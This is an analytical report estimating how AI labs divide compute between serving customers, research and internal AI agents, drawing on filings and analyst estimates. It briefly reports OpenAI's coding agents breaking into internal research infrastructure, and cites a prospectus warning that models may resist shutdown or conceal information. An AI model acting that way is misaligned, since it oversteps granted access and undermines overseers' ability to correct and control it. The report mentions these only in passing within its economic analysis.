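serving share = (1 − inference gross margin) × revenue ÷ compute expense

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.555 billion. Serving customers cost about 15% of that, or $1.73 billion, which was 31% of the quarter's compute expense of about $5.56 billion. Other compute cost about 33% of revenue, which left 52% after compute expense.

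The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 85% applies to the second quarter. Each percentage point of margin changes the serving share by about two points, so a margin of 80% would give 42%, and a margin of 90% would give 21%.
- Compute accounts for the whole 15%. If customer support or payment fees are in there too, the serving share is lower.
- The 15% covers free users. If Anthropic records the cost of free use under sales and marketing, the serving share is higher.
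- Revenue and compute expense cover the same sales. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies' marketplaces, mainly Amazon's and Google's. Anthropic counts those sales in full, so its compute expense has to include the machines behind them.

Downing's "less than a third" covers the first half of the year, not the second quarter alone. If the margin was 85% in both quarters, serving cost $2.44 billion, or 27% of the first-half bill. But the margin was probably lower in the first quarter. SemiAnalysis also put the incremental margin, the margin on each additional dollar of revenue, at nearly 90%. If Anthropic had a 90% margin on the revenue it added between the two quarters, serving cost about $1.05 billion in the first quarter, for a margin of 78%. Serving would then have cost $2.78 billion over the half-year, or 31% of the bill.

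Both results fit Downing's account, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Downing's split and SemiAnalysis's margin may both come from the same estimate by Anthropic.

The 41% margin is harder to match with the filing. Subtracting all compute leaves 28% of revenue in the first quarter, 52% in the second and 45% for the half-year. The third quarter comes closest, at 42%, but Anthropic did not file those results until six days after the discussion. The analysts may have estimated them, as Anthropic had already shown investors third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, and Mowshowitz notes that readers could work out the quarter's results in various ways. The 41% could also be for another period, or subtract some other cost as well as compute.

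If the two margins cover the same period, they give serving's share of compute, and no revenue figure is needed. Serving cost 15% of revenue and all compute cost 59%, so serving customers used 15 ÷ 59, or about 25%, of the compute.

SemiAnalysis's estimates of revenue per megawatt provide another check on the 85% margin. It reports that inference revenue per megawatt rose from about $16 million last year to more than $60 million. If these are annual amounts, the 40% gross margin that the press reported for 2025 implies a serving cost of $9.6 million per megawatt, and an 85% margin on $60 million implies $9 million. A megawatt of computing should cost roughly the same from one year to the next, so the two margins are at least compatible. Serving became more profitable because Anthropic earned almost four times as much revenue from each megawatt, which SemiAnalysis attributes to newer hardware,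 better software and more capable models.

At $60 million of annual revenue per megawatt, Anthropic would have needed about 770 megawatts to serve customers in the second quarter, when its annualized revenue was $46 billion. If that was 31% of its fleet, the total would have been about 2.5 gigawatts, which is plausible for a company that reportedly had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's capacity in October at less than five gigawatts.

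### Compute cost per dollar of revenue

Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In the table, "about" marks values calculated from reported totals, ratios or growth rates. The compute figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the $6.8 billion that the press reported for the year minus the $4.381 billion that Anthropic reported in its filing for the first nine months.

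| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.376 billion | about $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.787 billion | about $1.39 billion | about $1.76 |
| Q3 2025 | about $1.38 billion | about $2.05 billion | about $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.04 billion | about $2.42 billion | about $1.19 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | about $3.39 billion | about $0.72 |
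| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | about $5.56 billion | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | $0.58 |

Compute expense fell as a share of revenue because revenue grew much faster, not because Anthropic economized. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose 1,368% and compute expense rose 300%. Fortune (2026) had reported the jump in revenue in August, citing documents for prospective investors that gave a preliminary figure of more than $11.5 billion, almost the same as the figure later filed.

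Anthropic's compute expense has grown about fourfold each year since 2023, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and had $41 million in revenue, so it spent more than $10 on compute for every dollar it took in.

The ratio can fall whether the serving share rises or falls. If Anthropic had kept its research compute constant while revenue grew, the ratio would have fallen and the serving share would have risen. If it had only made serving cheaper, both would have fallen.

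### The third-quarter increase

Between the second and third quarters, compute expense rose 78% and revenue rose 47%, which raised the cost of compute from $0.48 to $0.58 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic attributes the weaker margin mainly to the price of short-term capacity. About half of the third quarter's compute expense, $5.0 billion, was for short-term commitments, which the company says cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

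Anthropic also cut its prices, which it estimates lowered revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third, according to Sacra. Adding that amount back would bring compute to $0.56 per dollar of revenue, so the price cuts account for about two of the ten cents.

Short-term capacity could plausibly account for the other eight percentage points. At the second quarter's ratio of compute expense to revenue, compute expense would have been $8.44 billion on revenue of $17.556 billion (the actual figure plus the $600 million). Anthropic spent $1.42 billion more than that. If the whole excess was a price premium, the capacity that cost $5.0 billion would have cost $3.58 billion under long-term contracts. Anthropic would then have paid a premium of about 40%, which is believable for chips at short notice. The premium would be smaller if Anthropic also expanded its research faster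 than its revenue, and larger if the second quarter already included some expensive short-term capacity.

The premium also makes the split in dollars a less accurate measure of the split in chips. Suppose the inference margin stayed at 85% in the third quarter, so that serving cost $2.54 billion, or 26% of compute expense, and that short-term capacity cost 40% more than long-term capacity. If Anthropic served customers only from long-term capacity, they used about 30% of total capacity. If it served them only from short-term capacity, they used about 22%.

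Accounts differ on which suppliers were expensive. According to Dina, TechCrunch tied the weaker margins to deals with smaller cloud providers such as the British company Nscale. But Ontiveros described the Nscale contract as long-term, and said the short, flexible agreements were with the large cloud companies and SpaceX, some of which commit Anthropic for only 90 days. Anthropic expects to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open, under a program it calls Anthropic Direct. TechCrunch thought the fall in margin was more likely temporary than lasting.

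Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of about $2 billion in charges for matching charitable donations rather than compute. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, the operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Investors had seen a preliminary figure of 11%, according to Mowshowitz.

### The serving share since 2025

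Anthropic's filed figures support the $6.8 billion compute total behind Epoch AI's estimate of a 40% serving share for 2025. Subtracting the first three quarters from that total leaves $2.42 billion for the fourth, which fits the growth in the quarters around it. The filed revenue of $4.585 billion also confirms the press figure of $4.5 billion, but the filing does not confirm the 40% serving share.

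| Period | Serving cost | All compute | Serving share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $2.7 billion | $6.8 billion | 40% | Press reports of a 40% gross margin |
| First half of 2026 | $2.44–2.78 billion | $8.945 billion | 27–31% | 85% margin, with or without a weaker first quarter |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.73 billion | $5.56 billion | 31% | 85% margin |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $2.54 billion | $9.863 billion | 26% | 85% margin, if it still held |

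The serving share has probably fallen since 2025. The second-quarter figure alone is weak evidence, because the share would be back at 40% if the inference margin were 81% instead of 85%. Downing's split strengthens the case because it puts the first-half share below a third whatever the exact margin was, and the low end of the 2025 range was 35%.

Part of the fall in the serving share may come from a change of definition. The 40% for 2025 was a gross margin, which can include costs other than compute, such as customer support. Counting those costs as inference would make the 2025 serving share too high. Investor projections also suggest that analysts were using different measures. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, from June 2026, describes a projected gross margin of about 50%, rising to 77% by 2028. An inference margin of 85% in 2026 would exceed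 even the 2028 projection. Anthropic may have improved far faster than it had told investors to expect, the two margins may subtract different costs, or both.

Whether serving's share of the compute bill kept falling in the third quarter depends on how the cost of short-term capacity was split between serving and other uses. The 26% figure assumes that serving still cost 15% of revenue. If the cost of serving instead rose in proportion to the rest of the compute bill, its share stayed at 31% and the inference margin fell to about 82%.

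Spending on serving customers grew even though its share fell. Anthropic spent about as much on serving in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, roughly doubling the annual rate, while research compute ran at about three times its 2025 rate. OpenAI projected a similar pattern for 2026.

The share of Anthropic's compute used to serve customers has both risen and fallen. Even if serving had cost as much as the company's entire 2023 revenue of $41 million, it would have used less than a tenth of that year's compute. The share must have risen after that to reach anywhere near 40% in 2025, before research compute began to grow faster than serving compute again.

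### Closing the loop

Anthropic plans to use this research compute to have AI do more of the research. This is "closing the loop", which Mowshowitz also calls recursive self-improvement. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the prospectus, Anthropic claims its business will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

The commercial reasoning depends on how quickly models become outdated. About 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April, according to Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis. Many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Sacra says they shift work between the two as new releases change which model is best for a task. A rival that automated its research first could release better models more often and win those customers, which would leave it with more revenue to spend on compute and Anthropic with less.

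The third quarter offers some evidence that customers respond to model quality. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47%, and Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a temporary decline in the quality of its models relative to competitors'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and such rapid growth would probably have slowed anyway. By October 31, Anthropic's revenue had risen to about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), compared with an annualized $68 billion for the third quarter.

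Falling behind would also reduce the inference margin. Doug O'Laughlin, SemiAnalysis's president, compared AI with the chip industry, where the second-place company usually has a smaller market share and worse margins. Ontiveros thought OpenAI was already in that position and would have to compete on price. Others in the discussion were less sure, because OpenAI has a strong sales operation and many customers use several models.

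None of this proves that Anthropic would lose without closing the loop, because a company could also stay competitive through cheaper computing, better products or human researchers. The prospectus is also an awkward source for that claim, because Anthropic wants to interest investors in its plans but has a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong. Risk factors take up 94 of the document's 335 pages. The claim is good evidence of what Anthropic tells investors about its strategy, but much weaker evidence that the strategy will work or that a rival's success would be fatal.

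The plan has risks because it gives AI systems a larger part in building their successors. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its models may act in unintended ways, such as resisting shutdown or concealing information. Mowshowitz thinks the company still plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it sounds like a normal business.

Competition also affects whether Anthropic would slow down. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will adopt the rest of "Pacing the Frontier," a proposal to slow automated AI development, only if the whole industry does. Until then, giving more compute to automated research would fit the strategy Anthropic has presented to its future shareholders.

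## Google, Meta and SpaceX: labs inside companies with other uses for the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have their own financial accounts, and nearly all the compute they cover goes to building or running AI models. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are divisions of larger companies, whose accounts combine the lab's compute with compute for other uses. Google uses its chips to train its Gemini models, answer questions in the Gemini app and choose advertisements, and it also rents them to companies through Google Cloud.

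An outsider has to estimate how much of the parent company's chip fleet the lab uses before estimating how the lab divides that share between research and customers. Epoch AI has estimated the total compute each of the three labs uses for research and for running its models, but doesn't split the totals between the two. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) warns that the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain.

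| Lab | H100 equivalents, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 |

### Estimating Google DeepMind's share

In May 2026, Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind and Meta's lab each used roughly half of its parent company's compute. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute between them, so the two labs together would have had about 15% of the world's total. By September, Epoch AI had replaced the guess with a model.

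For Google, the model starts with the chips the company owned at the end of 2025. They came to about 5 million H100 equivalents, three-quarters of them Google's own chips, called TPUs, and the rest Nvidia's. New chips take time to install, so Epoch AI assumes that 69% were running, or 3.42 million. It then calculates DeepMind's fraction of those:

DeepMind's fraction = Cloud share × DeepMind's share of Cloud + (1 − Cloud share) × DeepMind's share of internal compute

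The middle values give 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46, or about 1.58 million H100 equivalents. Part of Google Cloud's compute counts as DeepMind's because businesses buy access to Gemini through Cloud. The same values divide the whole fleet roughly as follows:

| Use of Google's running chips | Share | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud: Gemini for businesses | 17.5% | 600,000 |
| Cloud: chips rented to outside customers, and other developers' models | 32.5% | 1,110,000 |
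| Internal: DeepMind's research, and Gemini for consumers | 28.5% | 970,000 |
| Internal: everything else, such as ad recommendations | 21.5% | 740,000 |

The 50% for Cloud comes from Alphabet, Google's parent company, and is the most reliable of the three inputs. However, Alphabet has not said whether it measures compute in dollars, power or chips. The other two inputs involve a lot of guesswork.

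Epoch AI bases the 35% on a comparison with Anthropic, which sold more AI to businesses than Google did and used fewer than a million H100 equivalents for all its inference. Gemini for businesses therefore probably took less than half of Cloud's compute. The share may be even lower than 35%. If Anthropic's serving share of 40% in 2025 also applied to its chips, it used only about 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference at the end of that year. Epoch's figure of 600,000 for Gemini would then mean that Google used more compute than Anthropic to serve a smaller business, which is possible if it charged less. Using 480,000 instead would lower DeepMind's total to about 1.45 million, so the total doesn't depend much on this input.

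The evidence for the 57% comes partly from an expense line that Alphabet calls "Alphabet-level activities," which is mainly shared AI research and development. It was $16.76 billion in 2025, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire research and development expense. Google's compute is also cheaper, because it designs its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI thinks an H100 equivalent costs Google less than $8,700 a year. If Google was spending $17.5 billion a year on AI research at the end of 2025 and half of it went to compute, DeepMind's research alone would have used about a million H100 equivalents. That would use up the 970,000 in the table and leave none for consumer Gemini, and Epoch AI itself thinks the result may be too high.

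SemiAnalysis estimates that an even higher share of Google's compute, about 40%, went to DeepMind's training. None of that training would be in the Cloud half, so only 10% of the fleet would be left for consumer Gemini, Search, YouTube, advertising and everything else. That is hard to believe for a company that earns most of its money from those products.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share of Google's compute is between 32% and 67%. The middle value of 46% is close to the earlier guess of half, but this adds little support for that guess because the same researchers used much of the same evidence for both. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents fall well inside the estimated range for DeepMind's compute, so it isn't clear which lab had more.

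DeepMind's serving share is even less certain. With the middle values, Gemini for businesses used 38% of DeepMind's compute. If a third of the 970,000 internal H100 equivalents ran Gemini for consumers, the serving share would be 59%. If SemiAnalysis is right about training, the serving share could be closer to a third. These figures overlap the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, but they are too rough to show whether Google favored research more or less than its rivals.

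### Alphabet's order of priority

Alphabet expected a similar division in 2026. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), held in February, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi forecast that "just over half of our ML [machine learning] compute" would go to Cloud. Cloud's portion includes Gemini, so outside customers wouldn't necessarily get more than half for their own work.

DeepMind nevertheless has the first claim on Google's chips. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said the company allocates scarce capacity by starting with what DeepMind needs to develop frontier models, then planning for Search, YouTube and Cloud. In July, Pichai added that Cloud gives priority to running Google's own models and products, according to a transcript by AllMind (2026). When customers want the chips themselves, Google increasingly looks for ways to put TPUs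 in other companies' data centers.

Google can meet DeepMind's needs first and still give Cloud more compute, because Cloud's needs may be larger. Pichai said the baseline for research depends on where the frontier of AI moves. A takeoff could therefore greatly increase DeepMind's allocation without a change in policy.

The order matters because Google is short of chips. Ashkenazi said in March that Cloud had ended several quarters in a row with more demand than it could supply (Alphabet transcript, 2026). Pichai said in April that Cloud's revenue would have been higher with more capacity. In an October interview, he confirmed that DeepMind's priority can limit Cloud's sales in the short term, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

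A Chinese report of the interview, 每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发，2027年算力难以锁定* (2026), adds that Pichai said Google was moving some compute from Cloud to frontier research, and that customers would find it extremely hard to secure capacity for 2027. February's forecast of "just over half" for Cloud may therefore be out of date, although the report doesn't say how much compute was being moved.

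Google Cloud's revenue rose from $17.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when it was 103% higher than a year before (黄, 2026, *谷歌重夺大模型第一，华尔街却不买账*). Google has so far given up some of Cloud's growth for research without shrinking Cloud's existing business.

Google has also rented chips from other companies to avoid turning customers away. Ashkenazi called this "a bridging strategy" and warned that it would reduce Cloud's profit margin. Pichai reasoned that Google can afford an expensive lease for about six months, until its own data centers are ready, if it wins a customer who stays for years.

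Google can move chips between uses comparatively easily because it mostly uses TPUs for its own work, and Ashkenazi stressed the value of shifting them to where the company needs them. Contracts with customers are a bigger obstacle. Cloud's backlog, the sales it has contracted but not yet delivered, rose from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $514 billion in mid-2026. Alphabet expected to deliver just over half of that within two years, or at least $32 billion a quarter, which is more than Cloud's total revenue in the third quarter. The backlog includes other cloud services and some TPUs that Google is selling outright, but customers have already contracted for much of Google's future capacity.

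### Meta's lab and its recommendation systems

Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and had 1.72 million running. It assigns 52% of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 81%, and adds about 90,000 that Meta may have rented. That gives the lab about a million H100 equivalents, fewer than OpenAI or Anthropic had.

The rest of Meta's fleet mainly runs recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements shown on Facebook and Instagram. These are also large AI models, and they support an advertising business with revenue of more than $200 billion a year. In mid-2025, industry analysts on a podcast estimated that these systems used 50–60% of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the compute Meta added that year went to the lab. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own estimate is rough.

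Meta's one official statement on the subject narrows the range only a little. The company said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, not to generative AI. If 70% of capital spending was for AI and 51% was for the core business, the core business's share would be made up of the 30% that wasn't for AI and 21% for recommendation systems. Generative AI would get the remaining 49%, which is 70% of the AI spending. If the core business got 80% instead, generative AI's share of the AI spending would fall to 29%. Meta also made the statement before it spent heavily on recruiting researchers for the lab, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg later promised them "industry-leading levels of compute."

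Meta has little cloud business, so it can use its chips to serve consumers without breaking a promise to a cloud customer. This still has an opportunity cost, because a chip that runs Meta's chatbot could instead improve its advertising or train its next model. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an analysis from April 2026, goes too far when it argues that having little cloud business lets Meta serve consumers without any opportunity cost. Epoch AI says Meta may begin selling some of its capacity in 2026, which could limit how freely it can use its chips.

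Meta also buys cloud computing from other companies. In 2025 it reportedly signed contracts with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius that are together worth $7–8 billion a year once in full use, assuming the Oracle deal lasts six years.

### SpaceX's leases to rival labs

The estimate for SpaceXAI is much firmer. Nearly all of its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has disclosed many details about them. Epoch AI assumes that the lab used both sites in full until May 2026, when SpaceX began renting capacity to Anthropic.

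| Customer | Capacity | Payment per month |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100 equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion |
| Google, from October 2026 | 110,000 chips (about 280,000 H100 equivalents) | $920 million |
| Reflection AI, a startup | Unknown | $150 million |

Together the leases bring in $2.32 billion a month, or about $28 billion a year. Google pays about $4.50 per hour for each H100 equivalent, more than three times the $1.20–1.50 that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's long contracts. At Google's price, Anthropic's payment would cover about 380,000 H100 equivalents, including 100,000 from Colossus 2. If Anthropic got fewer, it paid more per chip than Google.

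The lease may be one of the 90-day agreements that Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis described. If so, Anthropic could end it with 90 days' notice and would owe SpaceX about $3.75 billion, instead of $15 billion for a full year. That $3.75 billion equals 38% of Anthropic's compute expense for the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic classifies the lease as short-term capacity, it is also three-quarters of the $5.0 billion the company spent on such capacity that quarter.

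A short notice period lets Anthropic switch quickly if it finds cheaper chips. But if SpaceX can give notice too, Anthropic could lose the capacity within three months to a competitor that wants it for its own research.

SpaceXAI still has plenty of compute. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach about 1.8 million H100 equivalents by early 2027, which would bring the two sites to about 2.1 million. If all three customers pay Google's price, they would be renting about 700,000 of those. SpaceXAI would keep 1.4 million, more than twice what it had at the end of 2025. Ending the leases would increase its own compute by half, but it would lose $28 billion a year in rent. The rented chips aren't part of SpaceXAI's serving share, because SpaceX doesn't run its own models on them. Anthropic decides how to divide the chips it rents between research and customers.

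### Profits and promises

A large parent company can better afford to lose AI revenue than Anthropic, which has no other business to pay its bills. In the first quarter of 2026, Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion, compared with Google Cloud's $6.6 billion. If Google had given all of Cloud's chips to research, losing Cloud's entire $20 billion of revenue while still paying all its costs, the two businesses together would still have made an operating profit of about $27 billion.

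Alphabet has less spare cash than its profit suggests. It spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, 121% of the cash its operations brought in, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). It covered the gap by selling stock and borrowing. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital investment, had turned negative a quarter earlier for the first time since 2004, as Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers* reports. Losing Cloud's $30.7 billion of revenue could have removed up to about 70% of third-quarter operating cash. Alphabet could respond to such a loss by borrowing more or building less.

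The advertising business that provides this cushion also needs chips. If Google or Meta took too many from its recommendation systems, it would lose some of the income that lets it afford to divert chips. A parent company might therefore take chips from its less profitable AI products first. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer internal uses to protect, but almost all the chips they could divert serve the customers who pay for their compute.

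A parent company can also favor research by giving it new chips, without taking any from other teams. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors in remarks Stratechery quotes that the company first meets the needs of its own products, then invests in research, and gives the remainder to its cloud business, Azure. She said Azure's growth figure would have been above 40 if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters.

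Some of the customers who depend on these decisions are rival labs. Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceX, which both have competing labs, and Meta has a contract with Google. In a takeoff, Google could speed up its own research and slow Anthropic's by keeping capacity it would otherwise rent to Anthropic. But Google would have to honor existing contracts or pay for breaking them, and it is also an investor in Anthropic.

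## Compute for AI that works inside the lab

Outsiders can only estimate how much compute a lab uses for internal AI labor, mainly from what the labs disclose about their staff's use of agents. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers probably used around 1% of the company's compute to run coding agents, and even generous assumptions put the share at no more than about 10%. The share has probably grown since then, because the researchers' usage was doubling roughly every month.

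### Code, tokens and agent-workdays

Anthropic's June article *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. The figure was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a company-wide figure of 70–90%, although Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that AI wrote all of his own code. Fortune's headline applied the 100% figure to OpenAI too, but that may also describe individual engineers rather than the whole company.

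The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, and the company thinks even that was somewhat too high.

None of this shows how much compute the agents use, because finished code is a tiny part of what an agent reads and writes. If a line of code is about ten tokens, 1,000 merged lines come to 10,000 tokens, which cost 20 cents at $20 per million. To produce those lines, the agent may have read hundreds of files, reasoned about the problem, run tests and thrown away several drafts. At Anthropic, another copy of Claude also reviews the change, which uses more compute without adding any code.

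OpenAI has published figures that are closer to a measure of compute. Its post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) reports that the heaviest users went through more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day.

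*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports from OpenAI's records that the company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold. The researchers' growth amounts to doubling about every five weeks. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar rate when valuing the researchers' usage at the API prices that outside developers pay. But both results come from OpenAI's own data, so their agreement doesn't rule out a flaw in how the company counts usage.

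In July, OpenAI's agents broke into internal research infrastructure. The company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and cut one class of chip allocation by 59%, The News International reports, but agent usage kept climbing.

### The price of an agent's work

A biology search by Anthropic gives a rough idea of what agents' work costs. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude searched DNA data and found an unfamiliar enzyme system, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours. The price depends on the model and on how many of those tokens the agents read (input) and how many they wrote (output). Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to the blog post *Claude Opus 5.5 looks like a benchmark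 weapon* (claudenews, 2026).

| Price applied to all 210 million tokens | List price | Estimated cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| $4 per million (Opus 5.5 input) | $840 | $130 |
| $20 per million (Opus 5.5 output) | $4,200 | $630 |
| $50 per million (the highest price Sacra lists) | $10,500 | $1,580 |

The last column assumes that serving costs 15% of the price, based on the 85% inference gross margin that SemiAnalysis reported. The 15% figure may be too high, since that margin is an average that includes customers who pay less than list price.

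Even at $10,500, the search would have cost about 0.01% of the roughly $94 million that Anthropic spent on compute every 21 hours in the third quarter.

The token count looks suspiciously low. It comes to 221,000 tokens per agent, or about three per second if every agent ran for the full 21 hours, and current models can write much faster. The agents may have spent most of the time waiting for database searches, many may have finished early, or the total may leave out cached tokens.

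An agent works in steps, and at each step the model needs the whole session so far, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier searches. The provider keeps a processed copy of this text, called a cache, in memory so that the model doesn't have to process it from scratch each time. Reading from the cache takes little compute per token, but agents read many tokens this way. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans, and that the agents were mostly rereading text.

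In one software developer's log, a single prompt to Claude Code ran for 23 hours and used 3.57 billion tokens, as rulestack reported in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*. Twenty-two long-lived agents used 2.34 billion of those tokens, or about 106 million each, which is 480 times the figure per agent in the biology search. The jobs were different, but a gap that large suggests that the two totals don't count the same things.

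Suppose each of the 950 biology agents took 200 steps and reread an average of 50,000 cached tokens at each step. Together they would have read 9.5 billion cached tokens, 45 times the reported total. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, or $0.40 per million for Opus 5.5, those reads would add $3,800 to the bill. Leaving them out could understate the token count by a factor of dozens and the cost by a factor of about two.

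A token count also excludes the computing that agents start, which may run on ordinary database servers in a biology search but consists of experiments on AI chips in AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents used about $18,000 of compute over 800 hours of combined work, or $22.50 per agent-hour. The biology search cost $0.04–0.53 per agent-hour at list prices. The cost of the safety agents' experiments probably explains part of the difference.

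### How many agents the world's chips could run

Epoch AI has approached the question from the supply of chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarize an estimate of how many agents could run at once on the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model such as the one behind Claude Code. The calculation has two steps:

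number of agents = (memory shipped ÷ memory per chip) × agents per chip

Epoch AI starts its estimate with the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip, because that supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. It converts projected memory shipments into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiplies by the number of agents that one GB300 can run.

That second number depends heavily on the model and on how quickly each agent has to respond. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test that replays real coding sessions and keeps every simulated agent busy throughout. The test sets minimum speeds because a chip can handle more agents if each one responds more slowly. Wccftech reports that on this test, using the comparatively cheap model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and the older H200 ran 1.4.

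Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the same chips could run about 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents but only 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 30 to 60 million. At 57.5 DeepSeek agents per GB300, 1.9 billion agents would require about 33 million GB300s. Each GB300 would run only one or two Fable 5 agents.

Li and Bye's revenue figures imply a price per agent-hour, though they don't state one. They calculate that a fifth of the compute would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year if it served customers at current API prices. This range is probably for Fable 5, because its top is twice its bottom, as with the 30–60 million agents for that model. A fifth of those agents would work 53–105 billion hours a year, which puts the price at about $50 per agent-hour. At an 85% margin, each agent-hour would cost Anthropic about $7.50.

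Estimating from the chips gives a somewhat lower cost. A GB300 counts as roughly 2.5 H100 equivalents, so it costs about $5 an hour at the earlier rate of $2 per H100-hour. With one or two agents per chip, that is about $3–6 per agent-hour. An estimate of $3–8 seems reasonable for an agent that is always busy, though many agents are idle some of the time.

Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply that Anthropic had about 5% of the world's AI compute and OpenAI about 8%. If Anthropic also had 5% of the chips shipped through 2027 and used them only to run Fable 5 agents, it could run 1.5 to 3 million. With 1% of those chips, it could run 15,000 to 30,000 agents. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 63,000 to 126,000 full-time employees.

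Data centers may not be ready for all the chips in time. A lab with many older chips would also get fewer agents than its share of H100 equivalents suggests. The GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H200 but ran 41 times as many DeepSeek agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found a similar but much smaller difference across the world's chips, with inference capacity growing 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A lab could therefore save a lot of compute by running its agents on its newest chips and its experiments on the older ones.

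### Why better AI researchers make experiments more valuable

An agent that only replaces a researcher is worth about what the researcher costs, but one that also chooses better experiments can be worth much more, because the lab learns more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability, which it calls experimental research taste, separately from coding skill.

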